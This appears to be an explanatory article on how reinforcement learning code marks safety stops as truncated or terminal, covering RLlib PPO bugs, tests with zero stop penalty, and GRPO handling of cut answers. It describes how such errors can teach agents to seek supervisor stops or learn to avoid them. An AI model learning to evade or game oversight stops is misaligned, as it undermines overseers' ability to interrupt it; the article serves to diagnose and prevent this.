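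If new episodes start in a state with a value of 80, the target in the example becomes −1 + 0.99 × 80, or 78.2, instead of 48.5. The critic learns to value a stop as if it moved the agent to the start of a new episode with a penalty of 1. The worse the agent's situation, the more it seems to gain from being stopped, so this error can teach it to seek stops.

Gymnasium 1.0 changed the default so that these parallel environments reset one step later. The step that ends the episode now returns the correct final observation. On the next call, the environment ignores the agent's action, resets and returns the new starting state with a reward of 0. The training code has to discard this call, because storing it as an ordinary transition trains V(s′) toward the discounted value of the starting state. If the starting state's value is 80, V(s′) moves toward 79.2 and the target for the stop moves toward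 77.4, almost the same error as before.

Some programs never store the final observation. For these, TorchRL has an option, `auto_reset_env`, which PyTorch describes as using the current state's value in place of the next state's when an episode is truncated. The target for a stop is then r − e + γV(s).

This substitution is reasonable when a time limit interrupts a steady walk, because the states before and after the last step have nearly the same value, but it can produce very inaccurate values at a safety stop. If every action in s triggers a stop, with no task reward and a penalty of 1, the estimate for s depends on itself and settles at −1/(1 − γ), or −100 when γ = 0.99. A single stop is then penalized as heavily as being stopped at every step forever. With a task reward of 1 and no penalty, the estimate would settle at +100, however dangerous the next state is.

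### A flag in the wrong row

Setting the right flag doesn't help if another part of the library changes it. *Fix two substantial edge cases in PPO's value target calculation* (MatthewCWeston, January 2026) describes two such faults in RLlib, the reinforcement learning library of the Ray computing project.

RLlib's PPO code adds an artificial row to each episode so that the critic can evaluate the last observation. According to *How valuable are bootstraped values for PPO training*, a thread on Ray's forum, an episode with observations O1, O2 and O3 contains two actions, so the code adds a third row with O3, a copy of the last action and a reward of 0. When the code computes targets, it sets the value of a row's observation to zero if that row is flagged as terminated.

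The code put the flag on the artificial row of every episode, including truncated ones, which removed the value of the next state, V(s′), from the target. If a designer had marked a safety stop as truncated, the code would still have trained the critic as if the stop were terminal.

A reviewer showed the fault by printing the training data for a simple task in which the agent counts from 0 to 10 and earns a reward of 1 per step, with γ = 0.99. One batch of 16 steps contained a full episode and the first six steps of another, which the code cut off because the batch was full.

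| Starting count | Target in the full episode | Target in the cut episode |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.56 | 5.85 |
| 5 | 4.90 | 1.00 |

The environment hadn't changed, so each pair of targets should agree once the critic is accurate. MatthewCWeston described the fault for λ = 0, but it also appeared in the reviewer's run, which used λ = 1. The fault was easy to miss at the start of training. The untrained critic's estimate for the count of 6 was about −0.05, so the correct target for the last step would have been about 0.95, close to the 1.00 that the code produced. The gap between the two targets grows as the critic learns.

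The other fault affected episodes that did terminate. The code also put the flag on the last real row, which set the value of the last state before the ending to zero. In *PPO bug*, another thread on Ray's forum, a user tested this on a task with two steps and a reward of 1 at the end. With λ = 0 and a critic that already valued the second state at 0.95, the target for the first state should have been 0.94, but the code returned 0. In a longer version of the task, the agent chooses at the start between ending the episode with no reward and continuing toward the reward, and the fault makes both choices look worthless.

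One RLlib user wrote on the pull request (a proposed change to the code) that the truncation fault seemed to "massively affect our performance" and that training only on complete episodes helped. That workaround avoids cuts at the edge of a batch, but it wouldn't help with safety stops, because a stopped episode is truncated even when the batch contains all of it.

MatthewCWeston's fix removes the flag from the last real row and sets it on the artificial row only if the episode terminated. The reviewer agreed that this was correct for PPO but worried about V-trace, a method that corrects for data from an older policy. V-trace applies the flag to the step it is stored with, so the flag must be on the last real row to remove the value of the next state. MatthewCWeston suggested a setting that would choose where to put the flag for each algorithm.

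The proposal was still open in early February 2026. Ray's release notes for versions 2.55.0 and 2.56.1 don't list it among RLlib's fixes, though it may have been included in 2.56.0. Printing a batch that contains one stopped episode, as the reviewer did, is a more reliable way to check for the fix than looking at the version number.

### Testing with the penalty set to zero

A small artificial task can expose several of these errors before any training on a real machine. The agent starts in state A, where its only step earns 50 and leads to state B. Every step in B earns 1 and leads back to B. The test truncates each episode after ten steps and trains a table of values with one-step targets at γ = 0.99. The value of B should settle at 100. It settles at about 8 if the code merges the flags, at about 586 if the code bootstraps from the first state of the next episode, and at about 532 if the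 code stores the extra row from a delayed reset.

This checks the critic's arithmetic but not the whole training process. To test the whole process, the designer can set the stop penalty to zero and train on the real task. This is worth trying because the lander learned to avoid stops without any reward. If the stop rate still falls, termination itself may be acting as a penalty.

If the test uses the fast and slow actions with no stated penalty, the agent should prefer the fast action and keep triggering stops on 1% of steps. If its stop rate drops to zero, the flags it trains on are probably terminal, whatever the wrapper returned.

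A falling stop rate doesn't prove that ending episodes affects the policy, because the task's own reward may discourage the same behaviour. A lander that loses 100 points for crashing may learn to slow down even if the supervisor's stops don't reduce its return. A second run in a simulator, where the monitor records each stop it would have made but lets the episode continue, helps separate the two causes. If the stop rate falls equally in both runs, the task reward explains it. If it falls only when stops end the episode, the ending is affecting the policy.

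A stable stop rate doesn't prove that the code is correct, because positive and negative values can roughly cancel. When rewards are mostly negative, terminal marking makes stops attractive, so the stop rate rises. The designer should therefore look for a change in either direction and repeat the test after changing the reward scale or the discount factor.

### Training without a critic

Much of the reinforcement learning for language models has no critic. In group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the model writes several answers to the same question, and a program scores each one. An answer's advantage is its score minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation, and every token (a word or part of a word) in the answer receives that advantage.

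If an answer reaches the length limit, there is no V(s′) to add. The developer can score the unfinished answer as it stands, give it an extra penalty or drop it from the loss, the quantity that training minimizes. Suppose a group of eight contains three correct answers, three wrong ones and two that ran out of space, with a score of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise:

| Treatment of the two cut answers | Correct | Wrong | Cut |
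|---|---|---|---|
| Score them 0 | +1.29 | −0.77 | −0.77 |
| Score them −1 | +1.12 | −0.16 | −1.44 |
| Drop them from the loss and the average | +1.00 | −1.00 | none |

Scoring a cut answer 0 treats the cut as a terminal transition. The model learns to finish in time, but it also learns to avoid any sound reasoning in the unfinished answers. The extra penalty strengthens both effects. It also means wrong answers are barely penalized, because they now score higher than the cut ones. If the cut answers are dropped, the model learns nothing from them.

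DAPO, a training method that Yu and colleagues published in 2025, uses both dropping and penalties for overlong answers. The researchers argued that punishing every overlong answer adds noise, since it may penalize good reasoning only for its length. When they dropped those answers from the loss, accuracy on a set of competition mathematics problems rose from 30% to 36%. They later added a graded penalty, which is 0 up to 16,384 tokens and falls steadily to −1 at 20,480, so an answer of 18,432 tokens loses 0.5. In their step-by-step comparison, the penalty raised accuracy from 38% to 41%.

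Agents on multi-step tasks can run out of time or steps as well as context space. The developers of DeepSWE, a programming agent released in 2025, dropped all three kinds of unfinished attempt from the loss. One of their reasons was that an agent may happen to make a correct change to the code and then continue aimlessly until it reaches a limit. Rewarding that attempt would also reinforce the aimless steps.

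DAPO and DeepSWE deal with limits on length and time. Treating safety stops the same way would be risky, because the behaviour that leads to a stop may also lead to success when nobody steps in. Suppose a careful method succeeds 90% of the time, while a reckless one triggers a stop on half its attempts and succeeds on the rest. If the program drops stopped attempts from both the loss and the average, the reckless method appears to succeed every time, and training shifts toward it. If stopped attempts score 0, the reckless method's success rate is 50%, and training favours the careful method.

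Scoring the stop as 0 has the same drawback as marking it terminal, because both assume that the attempt would have earned nothing more. For a text-only task, a program could instead restore the text at the point of the stop, generate several continuations and estimate the continuation value from their average score. If an agent has changed files or sent messages, the program would need a copy of the agent's whole working environment and would have to run the continuations where they can't cause the harm that the stop prevented.
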